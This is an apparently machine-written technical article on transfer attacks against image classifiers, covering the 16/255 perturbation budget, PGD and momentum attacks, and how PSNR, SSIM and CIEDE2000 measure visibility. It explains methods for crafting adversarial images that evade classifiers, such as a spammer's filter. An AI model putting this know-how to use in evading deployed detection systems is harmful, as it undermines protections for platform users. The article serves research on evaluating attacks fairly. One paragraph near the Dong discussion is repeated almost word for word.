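# Norm budgets and visible perturbations in comparisons of transfer attacks

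## What is being compared, and where the 16/255 budget comes from

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, gives the wrong answer. The alteration is usually slight, so a person still sees the same dog or lorry, but the classifier, which labelled the original correctly, mislabels the altered copy. Researchers make such images to find out where classifiers fail. Real attackers could use them too. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a spammer who alters an image file so that a social network's spam detector misses it.

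An adversarial image is easiest to make with full access to the classifier, because the attacker can then work out whether raising or lowering each colour value in the picture makes the classifier more wrong. Someone attacking a company's online service has no such access. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the image on a model they do have, the surrogate model, and then uses it against the target model, which they have never inspected or queried. This often works because different models trained on similar data end up with similar boundaries between categories. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial images that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

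*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collected more than a hundred transfer attacks. Researchers rank such attacks by limiting how far each one may change the image and counting how often the target model then misclassifies it, so the quality of the ranking depends on the choice of limit.

### The budget and the success rate

A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers trained on the photo collection ImageNet, therefore holds 150,528 colour values. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single one of them. Researchers set a budget, written ε, and require

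$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le \epsilon ,$$

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. The usual budget on ImageNet is 16. Papers write it as 16/255 because software rescales colour values to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 250, and an attack would add 23 to the red, subtract 5 from the green and add 12 to the blue. With ε at 16, red can rise only to 136. Green falls to 59, which is within the limit. Blue would reach 262, which is within the budget but above the maximum of 255, so it stops at 255. The largest change is 16, so the L-infinity norm is 16, regardless of the smaller changes to the image's other 150,525 values.

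The success rate is the share of adversarial images that the target model misclassifies. For N test images with true labels y and a target model f,

$$\mathrm{Suc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_n)\neq y_n\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, which is much harder, and most comparisons of transfer attacks concentrate on the untargeted kind. Since a model that already misreads the clean photograph would hand the attack a free point, researchers usually test on images that the models classify correctly to begin with. The filter can leak. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, tested on 5,000 images, but one of their target models, a vision transformer, got only 94.7% of the clean versions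 right, so up to about five points of any success rate against it come free.

### The baseline attack and five ways to improve on it

Most transfer attacks are modifications of projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats one update:

$$x'_{i+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x'_i+\alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x'_i),y)\big)\Big)$$

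Here f is the surrogate model, and the loss 𝓛 grows as the surrogate's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change each colour value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the gradient's sign, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π then sets any value above x + ε to x + ε and any value below x − ε to x − ε. A further clip keeps every value between 0 and 255.

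With a step size of 2 and a budget of 16, a red value of 120 whose update is positive at every step reaches 136 after eight steps. A ninth step takes it to 138, and the projection returns it to 136. The value is then saturated, meaning its change has used up the budget. If the sign of the update flips, the value drops to 134.

The step size affects how often the projection changes a value. Wang and colleagues run ten steps of 1.6, which total 16, so a value reaches the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction, and it never overshoots. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, run 100 steps of 1 with a budget of 8. A value can reach that limit in the first eight steps, then be held there by the projection or move back from it during the other 92.

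PGD is a strong attack on the surrogate but a fairly weak one on other models, because it tends to find changes that exploit the surrogate's quirks. Zhao and colleagues sort the remedies into five families. Gradient stabilization carries over gradient information from other steps so that the update does not get stuck at a point peculiar to the surrogate. Input augmentation computes the gradient on resized, shifted or otherwise transformed copies of the image. Feature disruption replaces the usual loss with one that pushes the surrogate's internal representation of the image away from that of the original. Surrogate refinement changes the surrogate's training or architecture, usually to make it smoother. Generative modelling replaces step-by-step optimization with a separately trained network that turns any photograph into an adversarial one in a single pass, and the result is then clipped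 to the budget.

The gains over PGD are large. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, Zhao and colleagues measured a success rate of 79.6% for PGD against DenseNet-121 and 21.2% against the vision transformer. CDA, a generative attack from 2019, reached 99.2% and 82.1% against the same two models.

### How 16 became the default

The 16/255 budget owes much to a competition on adversarial attacks and defences that Google Brain organized for the NIPS conference of 2017. Teams submitted 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, and the organizers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 images that nobody outside had seen. According to Kurakin and colleagues' report on the event, the organizers split the images into batches of 100 and drew a budget for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Each attack program received the budget as an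 input. The organizers then projected every returned image back within its budget, so a program gained nothing by exceeding it.

An attack earned one point for each defence it fooled on each image. The contest did not score how the images looked and relied on a cap on perturbation size instead. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who entered the follow-up contest, write in *CAAD 2018* that the limits on perturbation size and computing time were meant to keep the distortions "visually imperceptible" and the attacks practical. They also give the budget as any whole number from 4 to 16, and at least one team read it that way and trained its generator on all thirteen sizes.

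So 16 was the ceiling, and the average draw was 10. The team that won both attack tracks, TSAIL from Tsinghua University, used a gradient stabilization method called MI-FGSM. It replaces the gradient in the PGD update with a running total,

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x'_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x'_t),y)\|_1},$$

and steps in the direction of the total's sign. The divisor, the sum of the absolute gradient values, puts successive gradients on the same scale. With the decay factor μ at 1, the setting the team chose, every past gradient counts as much as the latest. The untargeted entry scored 0.78 out of 1, against 0.35 for the best of the organizers' own baselines.

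Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) described the winning method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They set ε to 16, the top of the competition's range, for all their main L-infinity comparisons. They gave no reason for the choice, though one side experiment varied ε from 1 to 40. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of images, compared with 22.8% for the same iterative attack without momentum. Anyone who wanted to claim an improvement on MI-FGSM now had to beat results measured at ε = 16.

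This is an early and influential source of the convention, but I would not call it the origin of the number, since the organizers must have had some reason to stop at 16.

The organizers presumably had their own reason for choosing 16 as the maximum, so Dong and colleagues are an early source of the convention but probably not its origin.

The contest's influence is still clear in the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, which uses 16/255 "following common practice". MI-FGSM is the default optimizer in most of the other attacks they test, and their 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" images match, in name and number, the development set that the 2017 organizers released. Zhao and colleagues also adopt 16/255 as common practice, and neither team gives a further reason for it.

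Others used different budgets. The 2018 CAAD contest kept almost all of the 2017 rules but fixed the budget at 32 and told entrants this in advance. Li and colleagues used 8, half the usual budget, and added a separate budget of 5 in the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes) so that the changes would be "almost imperceptible".

| Source | L-infinity budget | What the ranking counts | Visibility measured? |
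|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, NIPS 2017 contest | 4, 8, 12 or 16, drawn per batch | Defences fooled | No |
| Dong and colleagues | 16 in the main comparisons | Success rate | No |
| Sharma and colleagues, CAAD 2018 contest | 32 | Defences fooled | No |
| Li and colleagues | 8 | Accuracy of the target models | Not among the evaluation measures |
| Zhao and colleagues | 16 | Success rate | Yes, with five metrics and a user study |
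| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Success rate | No |

Li and colleagues knew of a contemporary benchmark that looked at stealthiness and described their own contribution as mostly orthogonal to it. Wang and colleagues end their evaluation with advice on fair comparison that covers model weights, file formats and computing requirements, but not how the images look. This omission puts some methods at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues note that DiffAttack uses an image-generating diffusion model to keep its changes inconspicuous, and is less successful on other models as a result. Its average success rate is 48.2%, against 75.1% for the best generative attack in the same table, which has no column for how inconspicuous the changes are.

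### A stand-in for invisibility, or a rule of the game

Researchers use the budget in two ways that are easily confused. Some treat it as a stand-in for invisibility, assuming that people will not notice a change within the budget. Others treat it as a fixed mathematical constraint that confines every attack's search to a box around the original image, and make no claim about what anyone sees.

One reading of the norm budget is that it keeps perturbations invisible. An adversarial image is interesting because the classifier gets it wrong, but if the alteration turned a dog into a cat, "cat" would be the right answer. With ε at 16/255, no colour value can move by more than about 6% of its range, so an attack cannot simply paint over the object. The limit can also be checked without human viewers. Sharma and colleagues and Li and colleagues justify their budgets on grounds of invisibility,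 and Zhao and colleagues say that they use the norm to keep perturbations imperceptible, although they criticize relying on it alone.

Contests and benchmarks that are otherwise very similar have set the budget at 8, 16 and 32, and these differences don't reflect any change in what people can see. Sharma and colleagues won the untargeted track in 2018 with a network trained for a budget of 16, doubling its output to fill the new budget of 32. They explain that larger perturbations work better when any wrong answer will do. Doubling makes sense under a fixed cap, but it makes the perturbation easier to see. Zhao and colleagues object more generally that transfer attacks need larger changes than attacks on a model whose internals are known, and that a single norm is a worse guide to what people see once the changes are no longer very small. The norm is therefore a less reliable proxy for visibility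 at the sizes transfer attacks need.

The fixed-constraint reading avoids these problems because it is a weaker claim. Anyone can check an L-infinity budget by subtracting one image from the other, and the result is the same on any screen and in any year. The 2017 organizers could enforce it automatically on 156 attack programs. The budget also determines which methods belong in the same table. Dong and colleagues left out attacks that minimize the size of the change without capping it, because these methods cannot control the distance explicitly and so are "not directly comparable". If two teams report success rates at 16/255 on the same images and models, the difference between their numbers has a definite meaning.

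Using a conventional budget makes a comparison reproducible, but the choice of convention can change which attack comes out ahead. Zhao and colleagues also ran their attacks at 8/255, and against DenseNet-121 PGD reached 53.9% and CDA 45.4%, whereas at 16/255 CDA had led by almost twenty points. On their other three main target models, CDA still led at 8/255, but by less.

Another argument against the invisibility reading is that real attackers often have no need to be invisible. The spammer in Kurakin and colleagues' example wants the image to get past the filter and the message to stay legible, and it matters little if a reader notices some grain. Such an attacker has to preserve the meaning of the image. Zhao and colleagues mention a line of work on "perceptible yet stealthy" changes, such as recolouring a photograph, which makes no attempt to hide the difference from the original. This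 does not make 16/255 a good model of real threats, however, because an attacker who does not care about visible noise has no reason to stop at 16 either. The argument supports the cap as a laboratory rule for comparing algorithms, and weakens any claim that success under the cap measures the danger to a deployed system. Visibility does matter for attackers who have to get past a watchful person, and in those cases it is worth measuring directly.

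An equal-budget comparison is therefore fair on the fixed-constraint reading. It shows which method finds more transferable images inside the same box, provided that the other settings are also equal, and often they are not. Zhao and colleagues compared VT and DI, two input augmentation attacks, using images crafted on Inception v3 and aimed at ResNet-50. VT reached 68.6% and DI 65.4% when VT averaged over twenty copies of each image and DI used one. When DI also used twenty copies, it reached 76.5%.

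If the budget is meant to keep perturbations invisible, comparing attacks at the same ε is fair only if their images are about equally hard to tell from the originals. This is an empirical claim about human perception, and no choice of ε makes it true by definition. Papers switch between this reading and the other with little notice. Dong and colleagues observe that MI-FGSM reaches a required success rate with a smaller ε than its rivals, and add that the smaller perturbation is "more visually indistinguishable for humans". That is reasonable for two runs of one attack, but for different attacks it assumes that perturbations with the same budget are equally visible. Zhao and colleagues found that at 16/255 almost every transfer attack they tested was more perceptible than plain PGD.

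## How attacks under the same budget come to look different

If an attack changes one colour value in a 224 by 224 photograph by 16 and leaves the other 150,527 alone, nobody will notice. If a second attack moves every value in the same photograph by 16, some up and some down, the picture becomes grainy from edge to edge. Both perturbations have an L-infinity norm of 16, so both attacks can appear in the same table of results. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) uses almost this pair of cases to argue that the L-infinity norm alone does not make a comparison of attacks fair.

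Real attacks fall between these extremes. The budget limits only how much any one value can change. Attacks can still differ in how many values they push to that limit, how large the total change is, whether it forms fine grain or broad patches, and which parts of the picture it covers.

### Saturation, and why momentum produces more of it

Since PGD's steps are all the same size, a value's final position depends on how many of its updates go up and how many go down. With ten steps of 1.6, a value reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten go the same way, and one that goes up five times and down five times ends where it started.

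A simplified model gives a feel for the range. Let a coin flip decide the sign of each step. After ten steps the root-mean-square distance from the start is

$$1.6\times\sqrt{10}\approx 5.06 ,$$

and only one value in 512 reaches the budget. If a value instead moves in its preferred direction with probability p, the root-mean-square distance after T steps of size α is

$$\alpha\sqrt{T+T(T-1)(2p-1)^2}.$$

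Suppose an attack changes a pixel by 1.6 at each of ten steps, and the direction of each step is independent of the others. The pixel's root-mean-square total change is about 10.4 if each step has an 80% chance of going in the same given direction, 14.6 if the chance is 95%, and 16 if every step goes that way. Real gradients are not independent from one step to the next, so this model illustrates how steps that agree produce larger perturbations, but it does not predict any attack's figures.

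Momentum makes the steps agree, because MI-FGSM's running total changes sign less often than the latest gradient does. Suppose the gradients at one value, in arbitrary units, are +3, −1, +2, −2, +1, −1, +2, −1, +1 and −1. PGD follows each sign in turn, takes five steps up and five down, and finishes with no change at all. The running totals are 3, 2, 4, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 4 and 3. Every one is positive, so MI-FGSM takes ten steps up and saturates the value. (In a real run the two attacks would soon have different gradients, because each gradient depends on where the earlier steps have left the image.)

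Dong and colleagues measured this steadiness in 2017 by averaging the cosine similarity between successive perturbations over 1,000 images. The similarity is 1 when two perturbations point the same way, and it was higher for MI-FGSM than for the same attack without momentum. They also briefly suggested that steadier updates make the L2 norm larger and that this "may be helpful for the transferability".

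In this model, when T steps of 16/T have random signs, the root-mean-square distance is 16/√T, so the perturbation shrinks as the number of steps grows. Dong and colleagues found that the momentum-free attack became gradually less successful against unseen models as the number of steps rose from one to ten, and they attributed this to overfitting the surrogate. A shrinking perturbation would also make the attack less successful, and both may have contributed.

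### From PSNR to the size of the change

The root-mean-square change, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared change over all N colour values. Multiplying it by √N gives the L2 norm. Image engineers usually report the same quantity on a logarithmic scale as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, where a higher number means a smaller change:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\mathrm{RMSE}}.$$

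If every value moves by 16, the RMSE is 16, the largest the budget allows, and the PSNR is 20 log₁₀(255/16), or about 24.05 dB. On a real photograph, even a fully saturated perturbation has a slightly lower RMSE, because values near 0 or 255 can't always move the full 16.

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of their evaluation of 23 attacks, reports each attack's average PSNR at a budget of 16/255. The formula RMSE = 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20) converts these to perturbation sizes. For example, PGD's PSNR of 28.11 gives an RMSE of 10.0. MI is the paper's short name for MI-FGSM, and DI is the input augmentation attack that randomly resizes the image.

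| Perturbation | PSNR (dB) | Approximate RMSE | Approximate L2 norm, 0 to 255 scale | Approximate L2 norm, 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.11 | 10.0 | 3,890 | 15.2 |
| DI | 27.99 | 10.2 | 3,940 | 15.5 |
| MI | 24.85 | 14.6 | 5,660 | 22.2 |
| Every value moved by 16 | 24.05 | 16.0 | 6,208 | 24.3 |

The conversion treats a mean PSNR as if it came from one image. Because PSNR is logarithmic, the mean over many images corresponds to the geometric mean of their RMSEs, which cannot exceed the ordinary mean, so the true averages are probably a little higher than the converted values. The conversion could also err in the other direction, because Zhao and colleagues' formula uses the original image's maximum instead of the usual 255. If they applied it literally, the PGD change for a photograph whose brightest value is 240 would be 9.4 instead of 10.0.

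Even so, these corrections are far too small to close the gap between MI and the other two attacks. MI's change is about 45% larger than PGD's under the same cap and within a tenth of the maximum. Li and colleagues' L2 budget of 5 makes sense only on the 0 to 1 scale. PGD's L2 norm is about three times that budget, and MI's is more than four times.

The RMSE also limits how much saturation there can be, but doesn't determine it. The average squared change for PGD is about 100, out of a possible 256, so at most 39% of its values can have reached 16. PGD could also have moved every value by 10 and saturated none. For MI the average squared change is about 213, so at least 61% of its values must have moved by 12 or more. Otherwise the average would be below 213.

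Chen and colleagues measured RMSE directly, also with a budget of 16, and got lower figures of around 7 for PGD and around 12 for MI and its close relative NI. The step size and number of steps would both affect these figures, but they don't describe their settings in enough detail to explain the difference. Like Zhao and colleagues, they found a higher RMSE for MI than for PGD, but their gap is wider, at about 70%. The one-step attack FGSM pushes every value with a nonzero gradient straight to the limit, and the query-based Square attack does much the same. Chen and colleagues put the L2 distances of both attacks 130% above PGD's.

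### Larger changes and better transfer

Zhao and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for the finding that, among attacks with the same L-infinity budget, those with a larger L2 norm transfer better. Chen's team compared seven attacks that differ only in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates: plain gradient descent, momentum, Nesterov momentum, three members of the Adam family and a variance-adapted form of momentum. They crafted adversarial images on four surrogates from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, skipping any that the surrogate already misclassified. They then averaged the error rate over nine target models, three of them adversarially trained (trained on adversarial images to resist them).

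In the first experiment, each of the seven attacks ran until the surrogate's loss reached a fixed value, so all of them did about equally well on the surrogate. The Adam family had the largest RMSE and transferred best on all four surrogates. The other attacks ranked similarly on RMSE and transfer, except that plain gradient descent and the variance-adapted method swapped places.

Momentum tied with its Nesterov version for last place on both, which seems at odds with the figures of 7 and 12 but is probably due to the stopping rule. Momentum raises the surrogate's loss quickly, so it reaches the target loss early and stops while the change is still small. In the usual comparison, every attack runs for a set number of steps, and momentum continues to saturate values in the remaining steps. An attack's visibility therefore depends on the stopping rule as well as the method.

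The second experiment is stronger evidence because it intervenes on size. Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original image,

$$L' = L + \gamma\,\|x'-x\|_2 ,$$

and again stopped at the same classification loss. RMSE rose, and transfer rose with it for every attack on every surrogate. In the third they stopped each attack when its RMSE reached 15. Almost all the attacks then transferred about equally well. The team concluded that much of the apparent progress since PGD might come from perturbing more, and recommended holding the L2 distance fixed alongside the L-infinity bound.

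That third result is weaker than it looks because an RMSE of 15 uses 88% of the squared change that a budget of 16 permits. Nearly every value is therefore close to the limit, and the attacks can differ in little except the direction in which each value moved. Attacks at an RMSE of 7 or 10 have more room to differ, so the tie at 15 doesn't show that they would tie at those levels. The result also covers only seven attacks, all of them optimizers applied to the same loss on an unmodified surrogate.

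Other families of attack do not follow this pattern. In Zhao and colleagues' results, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, DI fooled DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of images and the vision transformer on 36.9%. These rates are about 19 and 16 points higher than PGD's, although DI's change was less than 2% larger. MI made a much larger change than either but reached only 85.7% and 31.4%. Using the full budget on every value is not enough for strong transfer either. FGSM changes every value by as much as the budget permits, yet in Dong and colleagues' main comparison it fooled Inception v4 on only 28.2% of images, slightly more than the iterative attack without momentum and far fewer than MI-FGSM.

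*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) provides independent support from tests on commercial image classifiers run by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. Across its attacks, the misclassification rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the L2 norm of the perturbation and at most 0.41 with the L-infinity norm. Some of the L2 correlation comes from the choice of attacks. The set included methods such as Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which look for the smallest change that works, and their perturbations had small L2 norms and little success on the cloud services.

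A follow-up experiment held the L-infinity norm constant. The researchers drew random perturbations that moved every value up or down by exactly 0.1, which is about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale if the images ran from 0 to 1. They kept drawing until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. These perturbations used no gradients, yet Google misclassified 39.1% of the resulting images, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. These rates were higher than many proper attacks achieved within the same budget.

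An attack that fills more of the box gets some of its success from the larger perturbation, but it is less clear how much more visible the added size makes it. Chen and colleagues treat a larger L2 norm as greater visibility, whereas *Transfer Attacks Revisited* notes that human vision is believed to be insensitive to L2 norms. Chen and colleagues must be right when a single pattern is made stronger, but the L2 norm can be badly misleading as a comparison between different patterns.

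### Fine grain and broad patches

Shuffling a perturbation's changes at random among the pixels leaves the L-infinity norm, RMSE, L2 norm and PSNR the same, provided no value goes below 0 or above 255, but the picture may look quite different. A checkerboard that moves alternate pixels up and down by 16 has an RMSE of 16, and so does one made of squares eight pixels wide. On an ordinary screen, much of the finer checkerboard blurs into even colour because people are poor at seeing very fine patterns, while the coarser one is easy to see.

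Researchers describe this property as spatial frequency: how quickly a pattern goes back and forth across the image. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, explain the standard tool, the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It rewrites an image d pixels wide as a sum of cosine waves,

$$\phi_d(i,j)=\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{d}\left(i+\tfrac12\right)j\right],$$

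where i is the pixel position and j the frequency. The wave with index j makes j half-cycles from one side to the other. In an image 299 pixels wide, the wave with index 31 repeats about every 19 pixels and the wave with index 127 about every 5. Setting some of the waves to zero and transforming back leaves a perturbation with only the chosen frequencies.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, used this to find out whether attacks gain from low frequencies in particular or merely from having fewer directions to search. They ran MI-FGSM on 1,000 images from the 2017 contest's development kit with a mask on the perturbation,

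$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta)=\mathrm{IDCT}(\mathrm{Mask}(\mathrm{DCT}(\delta))),$$

where DCT is the transform and IDCT its inverse. One mask kept the lowest frequencies, one the middle, one the highest, and one a random selection. Each kept the same number of waves, n × n, with n at 256, 128, 64 or 32. At n = 128 that is only 18.3% of the waves in a 299 by 299 image. The untargeted attacks had a budget of 16/255 and ran for one step or ten. The targets were a normally trained classifier, an adversarially trained one, and the latter with each of the four best defences from the contest in front of it.

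The low-frequency mask beat the other three masks throughout, so the benefit did not come from a smaller search space. It also beat unmasked MI-FGSM by a wide margin against the defended models, and the contest's winning defences added almost no protection against it. It gave no advantage in transfer between undefended models.

The authors then examined example images at 16/255. They judged the unmasked perturbations imperceptible but wrote that the low-frequency ones with n at 128 or below "are indeed perceptible", although a photograph of a standing woman was still plainly recognizable as such. They concluded that a budget of 16/255 does not guarantee invisibility. This conclusion rests only on their own viewing of a few images, and other people have disputed that ordinary perturbations at this budget are hard to see. It is still good evidence that the smoother of two perturbations at the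 same cap can be easier to spot.

Low frequency alone does not make a change visible. Guo and colleagues used an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a model whose internals they knew. As they restricted it to lower and lower frequencies, the patterns became smoother, but they called all of them imperceptible. These changes were also very small. When they kept only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, the mean squared error they report corresponds to an RMSE of about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, again assuming they measured colour values from 0 to 1. Transfer attacks at 16/255 make changes five to eight times that size.

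### What each kind of attack does to the pattern

Some attacks smooth the perturbation by design. The translation-invariant attack (TI) aims for changes that still work when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy takes a lot of computation, so TI approximates this by averaging each gradient value with its neighbours and then taking the sign. Suppose a row of gradients is +5, −1, +3, −1, +4, −2. PGD would move the middle four values down, up, down, up. Averaging each with the value on either side gives 2.3, 0.3, 2 and 0.3, so TI moves all four up. The steps are the same size, but the pattern is coarser under the same cap. Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested gaussian smoothing of the perturbation as well as the frequency masks and saw the same trends, which puts TI's shortcut among the low-frequency methods.

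Zhao and colleagues report a PSNR of 27.90 for TI, which corresponds to an RMSE of about 10.3. But they list its setting as a random shift of up to two pixels, which suggests that they ran the attack with shifted copies and left out the smoothing. Their measurements therefore do not establish how visible the smoothing is.

Before each gradient computation, with probability 0.7, DI enlarges the image by a random factor of up to 1.1 and pads it. Under this random resizing, the gradient consistently reinforces changes that work at several sizes, but not those that work only when they line up exactly with the surrogate's pixel grid. The resizing does not force many perturbation values to the limit, which is consistent with DI's RMSE of 10.2. Zhao and colleagues describe the perturbations from input augmentation as a mixture of low and high frequencies, and DI's look like noise in their published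 pictures.

Feature disruption attacks target the surrogate's middle layers, where units respond to patches of an image rather than single pixels. One such attack, TAP, also penalises variation within the perturbation, which favours smoother patterns. The five feature attacks in Zhao and colleagues' table have RMSEs between 11.9 and 13.2 after conversion, well above PGD's.

These differences are regular enough for a classifier to detect. Zhao and colleagues trained a small one on 400 altered images from each attack to identify which attack had made an image, then tested it on 100 more from each. In the 2022 version, it correctly identified 87 to 97 of the 100 test images for three of the five feature attacks. It identified only 18 for PGD and 15 for DI, which it confused with other attacks that produce similar noise.

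Generative attacks saturate the most, because clipping the network's output to the budget turns a change of +40 into +16 and one of −25 into −16. CDA's PSNR of 24.20 converts to an RMSE of 15.7, so more than nine in ten values changed by at least 12. Its perturbation is a smooth, repeating texture that is nearly the same from one photograph to the next.

NRP and DiffPure are purification networks, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. How well each one works against an attack gives indirect evidence of the perturbation's frequency. NRP was trained on smooth perturbations, while DiffPure adds fine random noise to the image and then removes the noise. DI succeeded on 81.4% of images after NRP but only 16.1% after DiffPure, whereas CDA succeeded on 3.9% after NRP and 62.0% after DiffPure. Zhao and colleagues attribute this reversal to DI's high-frequency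 noise and CDA's low-frequency patterns.

### Where in the image the change falls

The same change is easier to see in a smooth sky than in grass, because a busy background makes a faint pattern laid over it harder to see. Vision scientists call this effect masking. Suppose the values in a patch of sky stay within 1 or 2 of 200, and the values in a patch of grass run from 40 to 160. A change of 16 up or down is many times larger than the existing variation in the sky, so it stands out. In the grass, neighbouring pixels already differ by more than 16, so the change is easy to miss.

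Masking works best when the background and the added pattern have similar frequencies. Fine noise is hard to see in grass, but a broad blotch over the same grass may still show because grass varies little at that scale. Textured photographs therefore hide smooth perturbations less well than they hide fine noise.

PSNR does not depend on where in a picture the changes fall. In a picture that is half sky and half grass, an attack that moves every value in the grass by 16 and leaves the sky untouched has an RMSE of 11.3 and a PSNR of 27.06 dB. An attack that moves every value in the sky by 16 and leaves the grass untouched has the same scores but is much easier to see.

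The usual update rule does not account for masking. At each step, it changes a pixel of sky where the gradient is almost zero by the same amount as a pixel on the animal's face where the gradient is large. Chen and colleagues point out that gradients are typically very large at a few pixels and small at most of them, so much of the visible noise may fall on pixels that contribute little to fooling the surrogate. A generator that puts nearly the same texture on every photograph covers the sky too.

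An attack's perturbations can also follow the content of an image without being explicitly designed to. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate, and in Zhao and colleagues' pictures the version trained with an L-infinity budget produces perturbations that follow the shapes in the photograph, while DI's look like static. RFA is among the most visible attacks in the study by PSNR, which converts to an RMSE of about 15.1, roughly 50% higher than PGD's. Yet it is the least visible by SSIM, which measures how much of the original image's structure survives. It scored 0.751 to PGD's 0.714 and was the only transfer attack to do clearly better than the baseline.

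## Choosing perceptual metrics and checking them against human judgement

PSNR and SSIM give conflicting results for RFA because they measure different properties of a perturbation. The ranking therefore depends partly on the choice of metric, so it matters what each metric computes and how well its scores match what people see.

Most of the candidates are full-reference metrics, which compare the altered image with the original. Anyone comparing attacks has the originals, so can always use these metrics. A no-reference metric scores the altered image alone, which is closer to the position of a person who comes across an adversarial image online without having seen the original.

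### SSIM and the CIEDE2000 colour difference

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images one small window at a time. For a window x in the original and the matching window x′ in the altered image, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xx'}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_3},$$

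where μ is the mean of the window, σ its standard deviation and σ with both subscripts the covariance of the two windows. The first fraction falls when the brightness changes, the second when the contrast changes, and the third when light and dark no longer fall in the same places. The constants keep the fractions steady in windows that are almost flat. On the 0 to 255 scale, C₁ is usually about 6.5 and C₂ about 58.5, and C₃ is half of C₂. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

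Unlike PSNR, SSIM takes some account of masking. Suppose an attack moves values up and down by 16 in a fine grain that has nothing to do with the picture. The covariance stays at σ², and the variance of the altered window rises to σ² + 256. The last two fractions merge when C₃ is half of C₂, which leaves

$$\mathrm{SSIM}\approx\frac{2\sigma^2+58.5}{2\sigma^2+256+58.5}.$$

This comes to 0.19 in a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 1 and 0.93 in grass with a standard deviation of 40.

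SSIM is less sensitive to broad patterns. A perturbation might add a checkerboard of squares 32 pixels wide, alternately 16 levels lighter and 16 levels darker than the original. About two thirds of all 7 by 7 windows lie inside a single square. In those windows every pixel shifts by the same amount, so contrast and structure are unchanged and SSIM stays near 0.99, although the squares would be plain to see in a sky. A variant called MS-SSIM repeats the comparison on shrunken copies of the images to catch such patterns. Many programs also convert both images to greyscale first, which discards most changes of hue.

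The CIEDE2000 colour difference, often written ΔE, covers hue. The International Commission on Illumination adopted it to predict how different two colours look. The calculation starts by converting each pixel to CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness and two for hue and vividness, in which equal distances look roughly equally large. It then corrects for the unevenness that remains:

$$\Delta E=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2+R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}$$

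Here ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are the differences in lightness, vividness and hue. The S terms shrink differences that people notice less, such as those between two vivid colours, and R_T is a correction for blues. A ΔE of 1 is roughly the smallest difference that people notice between two flat patches side by side. Researchers usually average ΔE over all pixels of an image.

CIEDE2000 treats each pixel as if it were a large patch of colour, so it gives a one-pixel grain of purple and green the same score as broad purple and green blotches. The eye blurs fine colour patterns even more readily than fine patterns of light and dark, so an average ΔE can overstate the visibility of fine colour noise. It also makes no allowance for masking.

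A small example shows how much these scores can differ. A gently textured grey patch with a mean of 128 in all three channels and a standard deviation of 10 can be changed in three ways: brightening every value by 16, raising and lowering alternate pixels by 16, or raising red and blue by 16 and lowering green by 16, which gives a purple tint. Each change moves every colour value by exactly 16, so all three have the same L-infinity norm and PSNR.

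| Change to the grey patch | PSNR (dB) | SSIM, on greyscale | CIEDE2000, for a pixel at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values up by 16 | 24.05 | 0.99 | 5.7 |
| Alternate pixels up and down by 16 | 24.05 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| Red and blue up, green down | 24.05 | Above 0.99 | 18.0 |

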